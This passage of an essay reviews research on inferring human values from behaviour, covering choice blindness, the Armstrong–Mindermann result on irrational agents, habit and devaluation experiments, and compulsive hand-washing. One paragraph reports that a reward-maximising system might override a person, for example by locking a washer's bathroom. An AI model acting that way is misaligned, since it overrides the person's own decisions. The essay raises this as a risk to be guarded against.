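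IRL makes much the same assumption as the account she attacks, because it explains acts by the reward they bring. The obvious interpretation of the parent's act is that the parent loves the child, but a learner might instead infer that the parent values untidy hair or the feel of hair. To reach the obvious interpretation, the learner would need a planner in which emotions can produce acts directly, and some knowledge of which acts typically express which emotions.

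Preferences are hard to infer from expressive acts, because an act can reveal an attitude very clearly without showing what, if anything, the person wants done about it. Tearing up a photograph of someone is good evidence of hatred, but whoever tears it may not want that person harmed, and may be ashamed of the hatred.

### When giving reasons makes choices worse

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found that reflection can make people's judgements worse, so a learner that notices a conflict cannot rely on asking the person to think harder. They compared 49 students' preferences among brands of strawberry jam with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who did not. Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*, which takes its account from a popular book, gives a correlation with the experts of 0.55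 for those who simply tasted and rated five jams, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every feature of every course. Both exercises moved their choices away from expert opinion.

Expert opinion is a questionable standard for what someone values, because a student who prefers a sweet, cheap jam has not made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) used a more relevant standard by measuring how satisfied people were with their own choices afterwards. Students chose a poster to take home, and some weeks later those who had given reasons for their preferences before choosing were less happy with their poster than those who had not.

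Wilson and colleagues note that a change of mind after reflection isn't necessarily harmful, since the new attitude might be better informed. They expect giving reasons to change attitudes most when people know little about what they are judging, when their feelings and beliefs about it conflict, or when they happen to think of a reason against their first feeling. According to Mind Hacks' *when giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013), giving reasons does not distort experts' feelings in the same way. This is plausibly because novices mention whatever is easy to put into words, such as the lumps in a jam, and then judge by that.

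Direct replications of the jam study are hard to find. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel adapted it as a teaching demonstration, but this adds little independent evidence. The original study had 49 students, so its result is only suggestive, and designing a system around it would be rash.

### Reasons for choices that people never made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested how well people's explanations match their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

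Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time, and at most 26 per cent when swaps they mentioned afterwards are included. They caught swaps between very different faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. They generally explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the real ones. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, which could not have been their reasons for the original choice. Others described the face they had chosen. One, for example, praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice "choice blindness".

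Hall and colleagues (2010) got a similar result with jam and tea in *Magic at the Marketplace*. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect many times, but the proportion of swaps that people notice varies widely. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* includes an experiment with 87 adolescents, and *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* tested 119 people. The highest rates in the table come from *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), in which 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer.

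| Study | Swaps noticed at once | Swaps noticed later |
|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | 13% | At most 26% in all |
| *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness* (adolescents) | 10–11% | 55–58% when asked afterwards |
| *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness* | 19% | 61% in all |
| Grassi and colleagues | 56% | 84% when asked afterwards, 92% in all |

Grassi and colleagues think that many people see the swap and keep quiet. Ten of their participants never mentioned a swap during the experiment. When later shown all the pairs and asked which had been swapped, these ten picked out an average of 6.7 of the 8 swapped pairs. Nine of the ten had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted making up reasons for them. Participants' pupils also widened more when the wrong picture appeared, even on swaps they did not report.

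Johansson had considered this possibility and, according to the British Psychological Society, said that interviews with his participants showed the effect was real and that they weren't just afraid to speak up. Differences between the two experiments could also have affected the results, since a card trick is more convincing than a picture on a screen, and eight swaps give people more chances to become suspicious than three. But 10 of the 41 participants in the computer experiment spoke up on the first swap and 31 identified it later, so repetition cannot explain all of the difference.

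Many participants gave fluent reasons for a choice they had not made, whether they had missed the swap or were being cooperative. The disagreement over which explanation is right therefore matters less for a value learner than for a theory of self-knowledge. A shopping assistant that asked "Why did you pick this one?" and stored the answer as a value could be storing a similarly invented reason.

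People often know why they choose things. In Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine features, then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The correlation between these reports and the weights that best explained the choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of hypothetical homes, and 0.57 for real films. About half of the participants in the home studies had used only one feature, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only slightly.

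Morris and colleagues also paid other people to guess a participant's weights from their choices. These observers were less accurate than the participants, so the participants must have known something that their choices did not reveal to an onlooker. An AI learner might extract more from the choices than a human observer could, but the result is still a good reason to ask people what matters to them. However, the participants had just made many choices between options with clearly described features, so their task was quite unlike explaining a friendship or a bedtime habit.

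### When a quick judgement deserves trust

Both kinds of evidence can therefore mislead, so a learner needs some way to tell when to prefer the quick response. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) proposes a test. Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other experts whose intuitions worked well. They agreed that an intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has had enough practice with feedback to learn them. The person's confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition is met.

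One example is nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. But infections produce fairly regular signs, and the nurses had seen many babies and learned soon afterwards which ones were ill. If a nurse's snap judgement conflicted with a hastily written reason for it, a hospital's system should give serious weight to the snap judgement.

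The nurse's judgement is about a fact, so test results can show whether it was right. The conditions apply to values only if a quick choice can also be right or wrong about something, such as whether the person will later be glad of it. This is a modest assumption, and it allows the conditions to be applied to someone scrolling through videos at one in the morning.

Someone scrolling through short videos at night gets instant feedback on whether each clip is amusing and has had plenty of practice, so skipping a clip after two seconds is probably good evidence that they don't want to watch it. But the skip can be very poor evidence about whether they want to be awake and scrolling at all, because the feedback on that arrives the next morning, as tiredness that could have several causes, and the app may have changed what it shows by the following night.

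The conditions also help us distinguish Huck from the pedestrian without judging whose act deserves approval. Huck spends day after day with Jim and has many chances to discover that his impression of Jim is wrong, while the pedestrian who crosses the road never meets the stranger and so never tests the wariness. This suggests that Huck's unreflective response is better informed, although people can also be well practised at responding to things they would be better off ignoring.

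Kahneman and Klein warn that people can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. They retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who could predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. The smart pantry makes a similar mistake when it stocks crisps and then treats the empty bags as evidence of what its owner prefers.

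If a learner has both quick choices and considered statements, it doesn't have to discard either. When each is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the same value, and their errors are independent, the best weighted average is

$$\hat{v} = w\,v_q + (1-w)\,v_s, \qquad w = \frac{1/\sigma_q^2}{1/\sigma_q^2 + 1/\sigma_s^2}$$

Here $v_q$ is the value inferred from quick choices, $v_s$ is the value inferred from statements, and $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_s$ are the typical sizes of their errors. Suppose a learner infers from an experienced cook's quick choices that a herb is worth 6 to them, with a typical error of 1, and from their stated opinion that it is worth 1, with a typical error of 2. Then $w$, the weight on the quick choices, is 0.8, and the combined estimate is 5. Filtering out the quick choices would change the estimate to 1 and raise the typical error from about 0.9 to 2. For scrolling at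 night, the error sizes might be reversed, and the statement would then get most of the weight.

The formula fails for cravings, which bias every quick choice in the same direction, and for statements that people have adjusted to fit their habits. The learner can still use a large gap between quick choices and statements to decide where to look more closely. For example, it could offer the cook two versions of a dish without saying which contains the herb, then ask the next day which one they would like again.

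## The view that behaviour alone cannot separate values from compulsion or habit

The weighted average for the cook's herb depends on how far quick choices and stated opinions typically fall from what the cook really values, which nobody can measure without already knowing what the cook values. Other approaches also rely on assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour. A Boltzmann learner is built on the assumption that people mostly do what they want, and Frankfurt's followers assume that reflection shows which desires are really a person's own. Some researchers think such assumptions are unavoidable, because behaviour depends both on what people want and on how they turn wants into acts, and an observer sees only the acts.

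### Forty washes a day

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put this argument in mathematical form. They describe a person's behaviour as a policy $\pi$, which gives the action the person takes in each situation. The reward function $R$ gives scores between −1 and 1, and the planner $p$ contains all of the person's good sense, biases and habits. A planner and a reward function together explain the behaviour if

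$$p(R) = \pi$$

Many pairs satisfy this equation. For example, if a person washes their hands forty times a day, and their only alternative each time is to carry on with what they were doing, at least three explanations fit their behaviour.

| Explanation | Score for washing | Score for carrying on | Planner | What the person does | How a system should help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They value washing | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest score | Washes | Keep the soap stocked |
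| They hate washing and do the opposite of what they want | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest score | Washes | Help them stop |
| Washing carries no value | 0 | 0 | Washes whatever the scores are | Washes | No outcome is better than another |

The second explanation comes from the first by reversing the sign of everything. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$, so for any planner and any reward function

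$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

Few people consistently do the opposite of what they want, but believable explanations can be reversed in the same way. Perhaps the person values the eight washes before meals and after using the toilet, and would rather skip the other thirty-two. Their planner picks the best action except when a thought of contamination intrudes, and then they wash regardless. Reversing the signs gives a person who values the thirty-two extra washes and would rather skip the eight ordinary ones. Both versions predict the same forty washes at the same times.

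Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function and any policy, there is a planner that produces the policy from the reward function. They call the proof trivial, since a planner that ignores rewards and always outputs the policy is enough. The consequences are more serious for a system that has to act. Its regret is the difference between the reward it could have obtained for the person and the reward it did obtain. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the system does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

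Suppose a system must either supply soap or withhold it. The right choice is worth 1 to the washer and the wrong one −1, but the system cannot tell which is which. Either choice risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin is worth 0 on average, so its expected regret is 1, half the worst case. The system can't guarantee a lower expected regret.

### Why watching for longer does not help

Much of the ordinary ambiguity in IRL goes away with more varied data. If a person is known to plan perfectly, observing them in enough different environments can rule out most wrong reward functions. The remaining ambiguity, such as the scale of the rewards, is mostly harmless.

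The ambiguity about the washer is worse, because further observation cannot resolve it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and the three explanations still fit. Suppose the washer accepts a friend's offer of £50 to skip the next wash. On the first explanation, the wash was worth less than £50 to the washer. On the second, the washer hates receiving £50 even more than they hate washing, and so takes the money. On the third, the planner skips washes when someone pays. Most people would dismiss the second explanation because they assume that people like money. Caplan's gun-to-the-head test needs a similar assumption, that people do not want to be shot.

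Asking the washer what they want does not avoid the problem, because their answer is also behaviour. Someone who loved washing but always did the opposite of what they wanted might say they hated it. To use the answer, a learner must assume something about how people's statements relate to their values.

In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the paper by one of its authors, the same point appears in terms of probability. If explanations $A$ and $B$ predict the same behaviour, then $P(D|A) = P(D|B)$ for any observations $D$, and Bayes' rule gives

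$$\frac{P(A|D)}{P(B|D)} = \frac{P(D|A)}{P(D|B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If a learner initially assigns three times as much probability to a person valuing washing as to them hating it, that ratio will stay the same no matter how many times it observes them wash.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists also face rival theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. The post describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Physicists would reject it as needlessly complicated, but an engineer who believed it would make the same predictions. But the choice between explanations of the washer's behaviour changes what a system does, because one leads it to stock up on soap and another leads it to help the person stop washing.

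Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A program for a planner and a reward function needs only a short extra instruction, to apply one to the other, to produce the policy. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. A few extra lines also turn that program into any of the three explanations in the table, for example by adding "ignore the rewards", so all three are close to the shortest possible.

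They argue that a believable explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify which washes are compulsive and how strong the urge is. Similarly, in experiments on a bias called anchoring, irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include the size of the effect for each product. Under the usual simplicity rule, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's starting probability, so an explanation ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less likely.

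Judgements about rationality also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that the order of questions changed what people said about their own values. A believable explanation of the washer's behaviour therefore depends partly on who is explaining it, and a record of the washing does not contain that information.

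Armstrong and Mindermann say that this part of the argument is a conjecture. It has a weakness, because an explanation can be complicated even when no shorter one exists. A similar argument would suggest that physicists cannot use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the initial state of the universe, since one could always write the whole history of the universe into either. If brains contain something like goals and a planner, the believable explanation might be the shortest way to generate the behaviour.

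The objection does not help with reversed signs, however. A planner and reward function always have almost the same length as their negatives, so simplicity can't distinguish what the washer wants from its exact opposite. Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help much. Counting running time makes little difference to a planner that ignores rewards, because such a planner runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complicated would rule out all three explanations in the table, but a mixture that used one of them in some situations and another in the rest could still pass.

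### What a normative assumption adds

People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" not learned from observation. They hope that a learner given a few minimal assumptions of this kind could infer the rest from data. The simulations by Shah and colleagues are consistent with this, since their learner was nearly useless without extra assumptions of this kind.

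Designers will probably dismiss the anti-rational washer, but they still face a practical difficulty because several sensible assumptions fit the same behaviour and lead to different conclusions about compulsions and habits.

A learner could treat regret as evidence of error, for example. Suppose it assumes that people regret 80 per cent of the acts that go against their values and 10 per cent of the acts that serve them. If it starts with even odds on whether the washer values the extra washes, one regretted wash raises the probability that the washer doesn't value them to $0.8/(0.8+0.1)$, or about 89 per cent. But the learner cannot estimate the two percentages from observation alone, because it would need a list of acts already known to go against people's values. If the percentages were swapped, it would draw the opposite conclusion from the same regret. Treating regret as evidence of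 error is reasonable for compulsive washing, but less so for someone with a strict upbringing who regrets every afternoon off.

A learner could also assume that people go to trouble only for things they value. It would then infer that someone who washes forty times a day wants to wash less if they pay for treatment, but wants to wash more if they walk to a neighbour's house to find a working tap. The same person might do both. Assuming that most people value similar things would make it unlikely that this person values washing so often, but in 1970 the same assumption would also have counted against the conclusion that gay people valued their same-sex relationships.

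A comment under *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* shows how easily such reasoning goes wrong. A learner might plausibly infer that someone who drinks a lot of coffee would rather drink less but can't wake up without it. Yet people who try heroin then behave as if they want it, so a learner could equally infer that everyone wants heroin and that not taking it is the mistake. Both inferences fit the behaviour, and both treat part of it as an error.

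Once a system has classed some of a person's acts as errors, it has a reason to prevent them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system that maximises the reward it has inferred can get more of that reward by overriding an irrational person's behaviour than by leaving it alone. For example, a system that classed thirty-two washes as compulsive might lock the bathroom. They acknowledge that their mathematics does not include a concept of self-determination, so a designer would need to add a separate rule against overriding people.

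### Looking inside the person

Behaviour may be ambiguous even when the process behind it is not. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice stays in the game. She may want to win Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two motives give exactly opposite reward functions in this situation but lead to the same move.

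If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether she calculated from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she stayed in because she expected to win or to lose, provided that a variable labelled "probability of winning" actually represented that probability. Human brains have no such labels. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong in an online discussion whether even a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it would not without a further function that turned the state of the brain into beliefs, preferences and biases. Data on how people decide can therefore rule out some planners, but using it to find values requires a normative assumption about which brain processes count as wanting something.

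Armstrong later proposed such an assumption. He suggests looking for what he calls partial preferences in people's own mental models, where they compare situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. A system would find these partly by asking short hypothetical questions, since longer exchanges could give the person new ideas. It would then estimate how strongly the person held each preference and combine them in a weighted sum. Preferences about preferences would raise or lower the weights.

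Suppose, using made-up weights, that the washer's wish for clean hands counts for 5 and their wish to get on with the afternoon counts for 4. The system would conclude that they want to wash. If the washer also wishes they cared less about clean hands, and this halves the first weight to 2.5, the system would conclude that they want to get on with the afternoon. This resembles Frankfurt's view, except that the wish to care less need not change the conclusion. A weak one might lower the weight only to 4.5, and the system would still conclude that they want to wash.

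Armstrong acknowledges that people have to choose to define preferences this way, because nothing in the universe compels them to. He also sees that a system would need to work out what the contents of a mental model refer to, and suggests checking which features of the world each internal variable predicts. This could work well for most thoughts but may fail for compulsions. A compulsive hand-washer can feel strongly contaminated when their hands are clean, so the feeling would predict dirt badly. Armstrong finds it hard to say what to do about a feeling the person partly rejects, such as a fear of flying. He put the chance that this approach would lead to a safe AI at 10 per cent or more.

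### The rational agent inside the shell

Armstrong and Mindermann allow that each person may have one true reward function that observers can't identify. Some economists doubt that such a function exists. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise what the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls "preference purification", the practice of removing errors from people's choices to recover what they would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Sunstein and Thaler, who popularised the approach in *Nudge*, class decisions as bad if people would not have made them with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

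Infante and colleagues argue that preference purification treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, and the shell contains the hunger, inattention and habits that prevent the agent from acting on them. Psychologists study the mechanisms in the shell, while purifiers assume the inner agent's rationality without trying to explain it.

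In one experiment, researchers gave some students a coffee mug and asked how much money they would accept to part with it. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups had the same options, a mug or cash, but the median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. A well-known explanation is that losses weigh more heavily on people than gains of the same size, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

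Infante and colleagues make the same point about food. In a field experiment, workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier, even when the delivery time was the same. The time of choosing is no reason to want a different snack next week, so the pattern as a whole is odd, but that doesn't make the healthy snack the true preference and the unhealthy one an error. The pantry's owner is in a similar position, because they want fewer crisps when they are shopping than when they are on the sofa.

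Infante and colleagues accept that some errors are uncontroversial. For example, energy companies sell identical electricity at different prices, and customers faced with complicated tariffs often fail to pick the cheapest. This can reasonably be called a mistake because price ranks the options objectively. There is no such ranking for the choice between an apple and a chocolate bar, or for most of the habits a value learner would encounter.

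Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions Infante and colleagues' claims that purified preferences have no basis in psychology and that there is little evidence about them. He describes a woman who cares about her health, sometimes binges on sugar, and always regrets it. He argues that people don't need to suppose that a second, rational person lives inside her to see that she would rather eat fruit. In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

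Hausman is probably right that purification doesn't require a literal inner agent. One could define a woman's purified preferences as those she would have if all her attitudes were consistent. But she could become consistent by giving up either sugar or the regret, just as the students could settle on either price for the mug. Hausman's example seems easy because most people side with her regret, but siding with it is a normative assumption.

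### Priors from shared psychology

Armstrong and Mindermann treat people's agreement about one another's motives as a sign that they share assumptions. A designer could try to build the same assumptions into a learner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest starting from resource rationality, the idea that people make sensible use of limited time and brainpower. On this account, many apparent errors are ways of saving effort, and habits spare people from having to plan.

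Suppose that checking for a better route takes effort that the commuter values at two minutes each morning, and that one morning in ten it would reveal a route that saves ten minutes. Checking would save only one minute on average, so it is sensible to keep driving the old way. A learner that assumed resource rationality would infer that the commuter wants to reach work quickly and finds planning tiresome. It would also give more weight to decisions that people had thought about for longer. It would assign almost no probability to a planner that always chose the worst option, because carefully working out how to defeat one's own aims saves no effort.

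Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that this approach may avoid the problem that defeats simplicity. They favour it partly because it makes sense of people as rational creatures, and they acknowledge that this is a normative choice. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas but doubted that they would work in practice, partly because the ideas seemed to assume that people's goals match those of evolution. The approach also suits habits better than compulsions. Forty compulsive washes of two minutes each take well over an hour, which is hard to explain as a way to save effort.

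### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that people can often tell what someone values without seeing any relevant behaviour. Almost everyone would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom, although few have ever had to show it. Observers infer this from more basic values, such as health. They can infer from Miriam's flu vaccination that she wants to avoid flu, or predict from her wish to avoid flu that she will value the vaccination.

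De Font-Reaulx expresses the value of an outcome $o$ as

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where $r(o)$ is how much the person values $o$ for its own sake and each $x_i$ is something that $o$ might affect. The impact is the difference in expected value that the person believes $o$ would make. Suppose the washer wants only to avoid an illness that they would rate at −100, and believes that each wash cuts the risk from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. A wash is then worth 4 to them. If it really cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent, it is worth 0.01. A learner that understood this would see that the washer values health, and that the extra washes depend on a belief it could help to correct.

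This improves on recording that the washer likes washing, but the theorem still applies. The formula is linear, so reversing the sign of every basic value reverses all the others too and leaves the relations between them unchanged. The learner still has to assume at least one value at the start, such as that the person dislikes being ill. De Font-Reaulx accepts that many sets of values can produce the same behaviour. The paper also leaves open what an AI system should do for someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it is nearly harmless. Many compulsive washers may know that the fifth wash in a row protects nobody, in which case there is no false belief to correct.

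### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of trying to satisfy a person's preferences. The people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. The pantry might have a rule against ordering larger bags without asking. An assistant to the washer might order soap on request, mention the cracked skin, help to find treatment if asked, and never hide the soap. It could follow these rules without anyone deciding which of the forty washes expressed the washer's values.

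This reply gives up the most, because it abandons trying to recover a complete set of values from behaviour. It is also the most practical for compulsions, where a wrong inference can do a lot of harm and even the person may be unsure what they want. But it still requires inference, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person being helped. An assistant that notices the washer running out of soap for the third time in a week still has to guess whether a reminder to buy more would be welcome.

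## Do habitual and compulsive acts follow the person's current goals?

Whether an assistant should remind the washer to buy soap depends partly on whether the washing still achieves anything they want. A habit or compulsion is fair evidence of what people want now if they stop once its result is no longer useful to them. If they continue anyway, it is poor evidence of their present values, though it may still be evidence of past ones. Caplan's position is easiest to defend if habits and cravings follow current goals, while modelling how habits form is worthwhile only if they sometimes don't.

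Everyday behaviour rarely shows whether habitual acts follow a person's current goals, because habits and goals usually lead to the same action. Someone driving to work would take the same road out of habit or after careful planning. In a test called outcome devaluation, experimenters therefore make the result of an action less attractive, without letting the subject relearn the action, and see whether the behaviour changes.

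### Rats and the food that made them ill

Gershman and colleagues describe a classic experiment by Adams. Rats first learned to press a lever for food. Adams then took the lever away and paired the food with a drug that causes nausea. When the lever came back, rats with moderate training mostly left it alone, but rats with long training kept pressing it.

During this last stage the lever produced no food, as *Investigating habits* explains. If food had appeared, the rats could have learned that pressing now had a bad result, as the vending-machine agent did after five disgusting bags of crisps. Without food, a rat could press less only by combining two things it had learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that this food is now bad. A model-based agent can combine them, but a model-free agent can't.

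Like the vending-machine agent's purchases, the overtrained rats' pressing is better evidence of what they used to want than of what they want now.

### Attempts to build habits in people

After moderate training, people adjust as the rats did. In an experiment described in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Valentin and colleagues taught people two actions that each earned a different food, then let them eat one food until they wanted no more of it. The participants then chose the action for that food less often, even though neither action produced food during the test.

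Researchers have found it much harder to show that long training removes this flexibility. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) trained 16 people for one day and 15 for three days to press keys for two snacks. After participants had eaten their fill of one snack, the three-day group reduced their key presses for it less than the one-day group did. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) calls this the only experiment to have produced habits in people through extensive repetition, and reports five failed attempts to induce habits.

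In the first experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks. Some practised twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The second experiment used a loud noise instead of shocks, and the third was a fast game with rewards. The last two copied the snack experiment as closely as possible. In all five experiments, longer training failed to make people less responsive to the change in what they wanted.

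The table shows the results of the two copies. The middle columns give the change in key presses per second from the end of training to the test, and the last column gives the difference between them.

| Copy | Training | Average presses during training | Change for the snack still wanted | Change for the other snack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 day | 1,897 | +0.42 | −0.24 | 0.66 |
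| First | 3 days | 8,642 | +0.44 | −0.40 | 0.84 |
| Second | 1 day | 2,105 | +0.31 | −1.1 | 1.4 |
| Second | 3 days | 11,407 | −0.26 | −1.65 | 1.4 |

If three days of training had created a habit, the difference would have been smaller in the three-day groups. It was slightly larger in the first replication and the same in the second. De Wit and colleagues calculated that both sets of data were almost four times as probable if the extra training had no effect as if it had one.

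A small difference in procedure might explain the original result, though de Wit and colleagues suspect that it hardly mattered. They reminded participants every day that they needn't press for a snack they didn't want. Tricomi and colleagues did so only on the first day, so their three-day group had last heard the reminder two days before the test, while their one-day group had heard it the same day.

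Newer work has had more success producing habits in the laboratory. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training on a phone game made people less sensitive to devaluation. But the participants who engaged most with the game, and so got the most practice and the most rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that repetition alone builds habits. An exploratory analysis also linked model-free learning to goal-directed behaviour, although most researchers would have expected a link to habit.

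*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* presents a task that produces inflexible responses within about an hour. The experimenters had to exclude about half the participants from one version and 30 per cent from another, and they had not yet tested whether the task predicts habits outside the laboratory.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that the test can also misclassify goal-directed acts as habits when experimenters devalue an outcome too weakly. Someone who has eaten a bowl of crisps may still want a few more, and so have a good reason to keep pressing. A value learner could make the same mistake if a person announced a diet but kept buying crisps, because the person may still want them.

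No one has found a reliable way to turn a new action into a rigid habit within a few days. We can infer little from this about habits that people have had for twenty years, which are the ones an AI assistant would mostly encounter.

### Stale popcorn

In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) studied an existing habit, eating popcorn at the cinema. They gave popcorn to 98 people who were about to watch 15 minutes of film trailers in a campus cinema. Some got popcorn made an hour earlier, and others got week-old popcorn. Another 60 people got the same popcorn in a meeting room, where they watched music videos. Everyone later rated the popcorn and reported how often they ate popcorn at the cinema, which was the measure of habit.

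In a second experiment, all 89 participants sat in the cinema, but each box had a handle that kept one hand occupied, so some people ate with their usual hand and others with their other hand. The table shows how much more fresh popcorn than stale people ate, estimated in percentage points of a box.

| Popcorn habit | First experiment: cinema | First experiment: meeting room | Second experiment: usual hand | Second experiment: other hand |
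|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30 | 11 | 12 | 0 |
| Moderate | 20 | 17 | 1 | 6 |
| Strong | 10 | 23 | −9 | 13 |

People with strong habits disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else, but in the cinema they ate about 63 per cent of the box whether it was fresh or stale. In the meeting room they ate about half as much stale popcorn as fresh. Eating with the non-dominant hand had a similar effect, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. Neal and colleagues conclude that the cinema triggers the habit and that an unfamiliar movement interrupts it, after which people go back to eating what they like.

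The evidence is weaker than it looks from the 63 per cent figure. The 10-point difference for people with strong habits in the cinema has a standard error of about 7, so they could have eaten anywhere from 23 points less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh to 4 points more. In each experiment overall, people who liked their popcorn more ate more of it, and Neal and colleagues found no clear sign that this relationship was weaker in people with strong habits. The researchers also had no control over who had a habit.

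If the researchers are right, how much popcorn a habitual popcorn eater eats at the cinema is weak evidence of whether they like that popcorn. It does suggest that they used to like cinema popcorn, since 17 of 22 people in a pilot study said they ate it for the taste. How much the same person eats in a meeting room is better evidence of whether they like it now.

Other habits fail in a way that misleads a learner less than the popcorn habit, in which people no longer want the result. Wood and colleagues retell the story of a professor who walks to the usual door of his office building, although he knows the door is closed for renovation. When he reaches it, he notices his mistake and heads for another door. He still wants to get into the building, so his walk is good evidence of his goal, though not of which door he'd choose if he thought about it.

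### How often habits conflict with intentions

Researchers design laboratory tests to create conflicts between habits and goals, so these tests can't show how common such conflicts are. Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, asked people to keep hourly diaries and counted an act as habitual if the person did it almost daily in a stable setting. People tended to think about something else during these acts.

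This definition doesn't separate starting an act out of habit from carrying it out by habit. Someone may think hard about whether to visit a friend and then drive there with hardly a thought. In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) therefore asked about both. They prompted 105 people in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week to report what they were doing. People started 65 per cent of the acts out of habit and carried out 88 per cent at least partly by habit, and 76 per cent of the acts matched their intentions.

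According to the University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025), 46 per cent of acts were both triggered by habit and intended. By subtraction, about 19 per cent were triggered by habit and not intended. (*Life on autopilot* (2025), a news report on the research, gives 17 per cent.) The same arithmetic gives the share of acts that matched intentions:

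$$\frac{46}{65} \approx 71\% \ \text{with a habitual trigger}, \qquad \frac{76-46}{100-65} \approx 86\% \ \text{without one}$$

Habit-triggered acts were therefore somewhat less likely to be intended, but most of them were. A learner that discarded every habit-triggered act would remove the 19 per cent that didn't match people's intentions, but also the 46 per cent that did.

These figures depend on people knowing why they act, and they may understate the role of habit. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, studied how 809 adults responded to a request for help and how 112 students drank coffee. Habit predicted behaviour at least as well as mood and other inner states, but people tended to overlook it when they explained their behaviour. Someone who always has coffee at ten may report an intention to drink it mainly because they are holding a cup. People can also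 intend to do something without endorsing it, as when someone intends to have a cigarette and wishes they didn't. Still, the average daily habit seems to be decent evidence of what a person currently intends to do.

### Compulsions and the wish for relief

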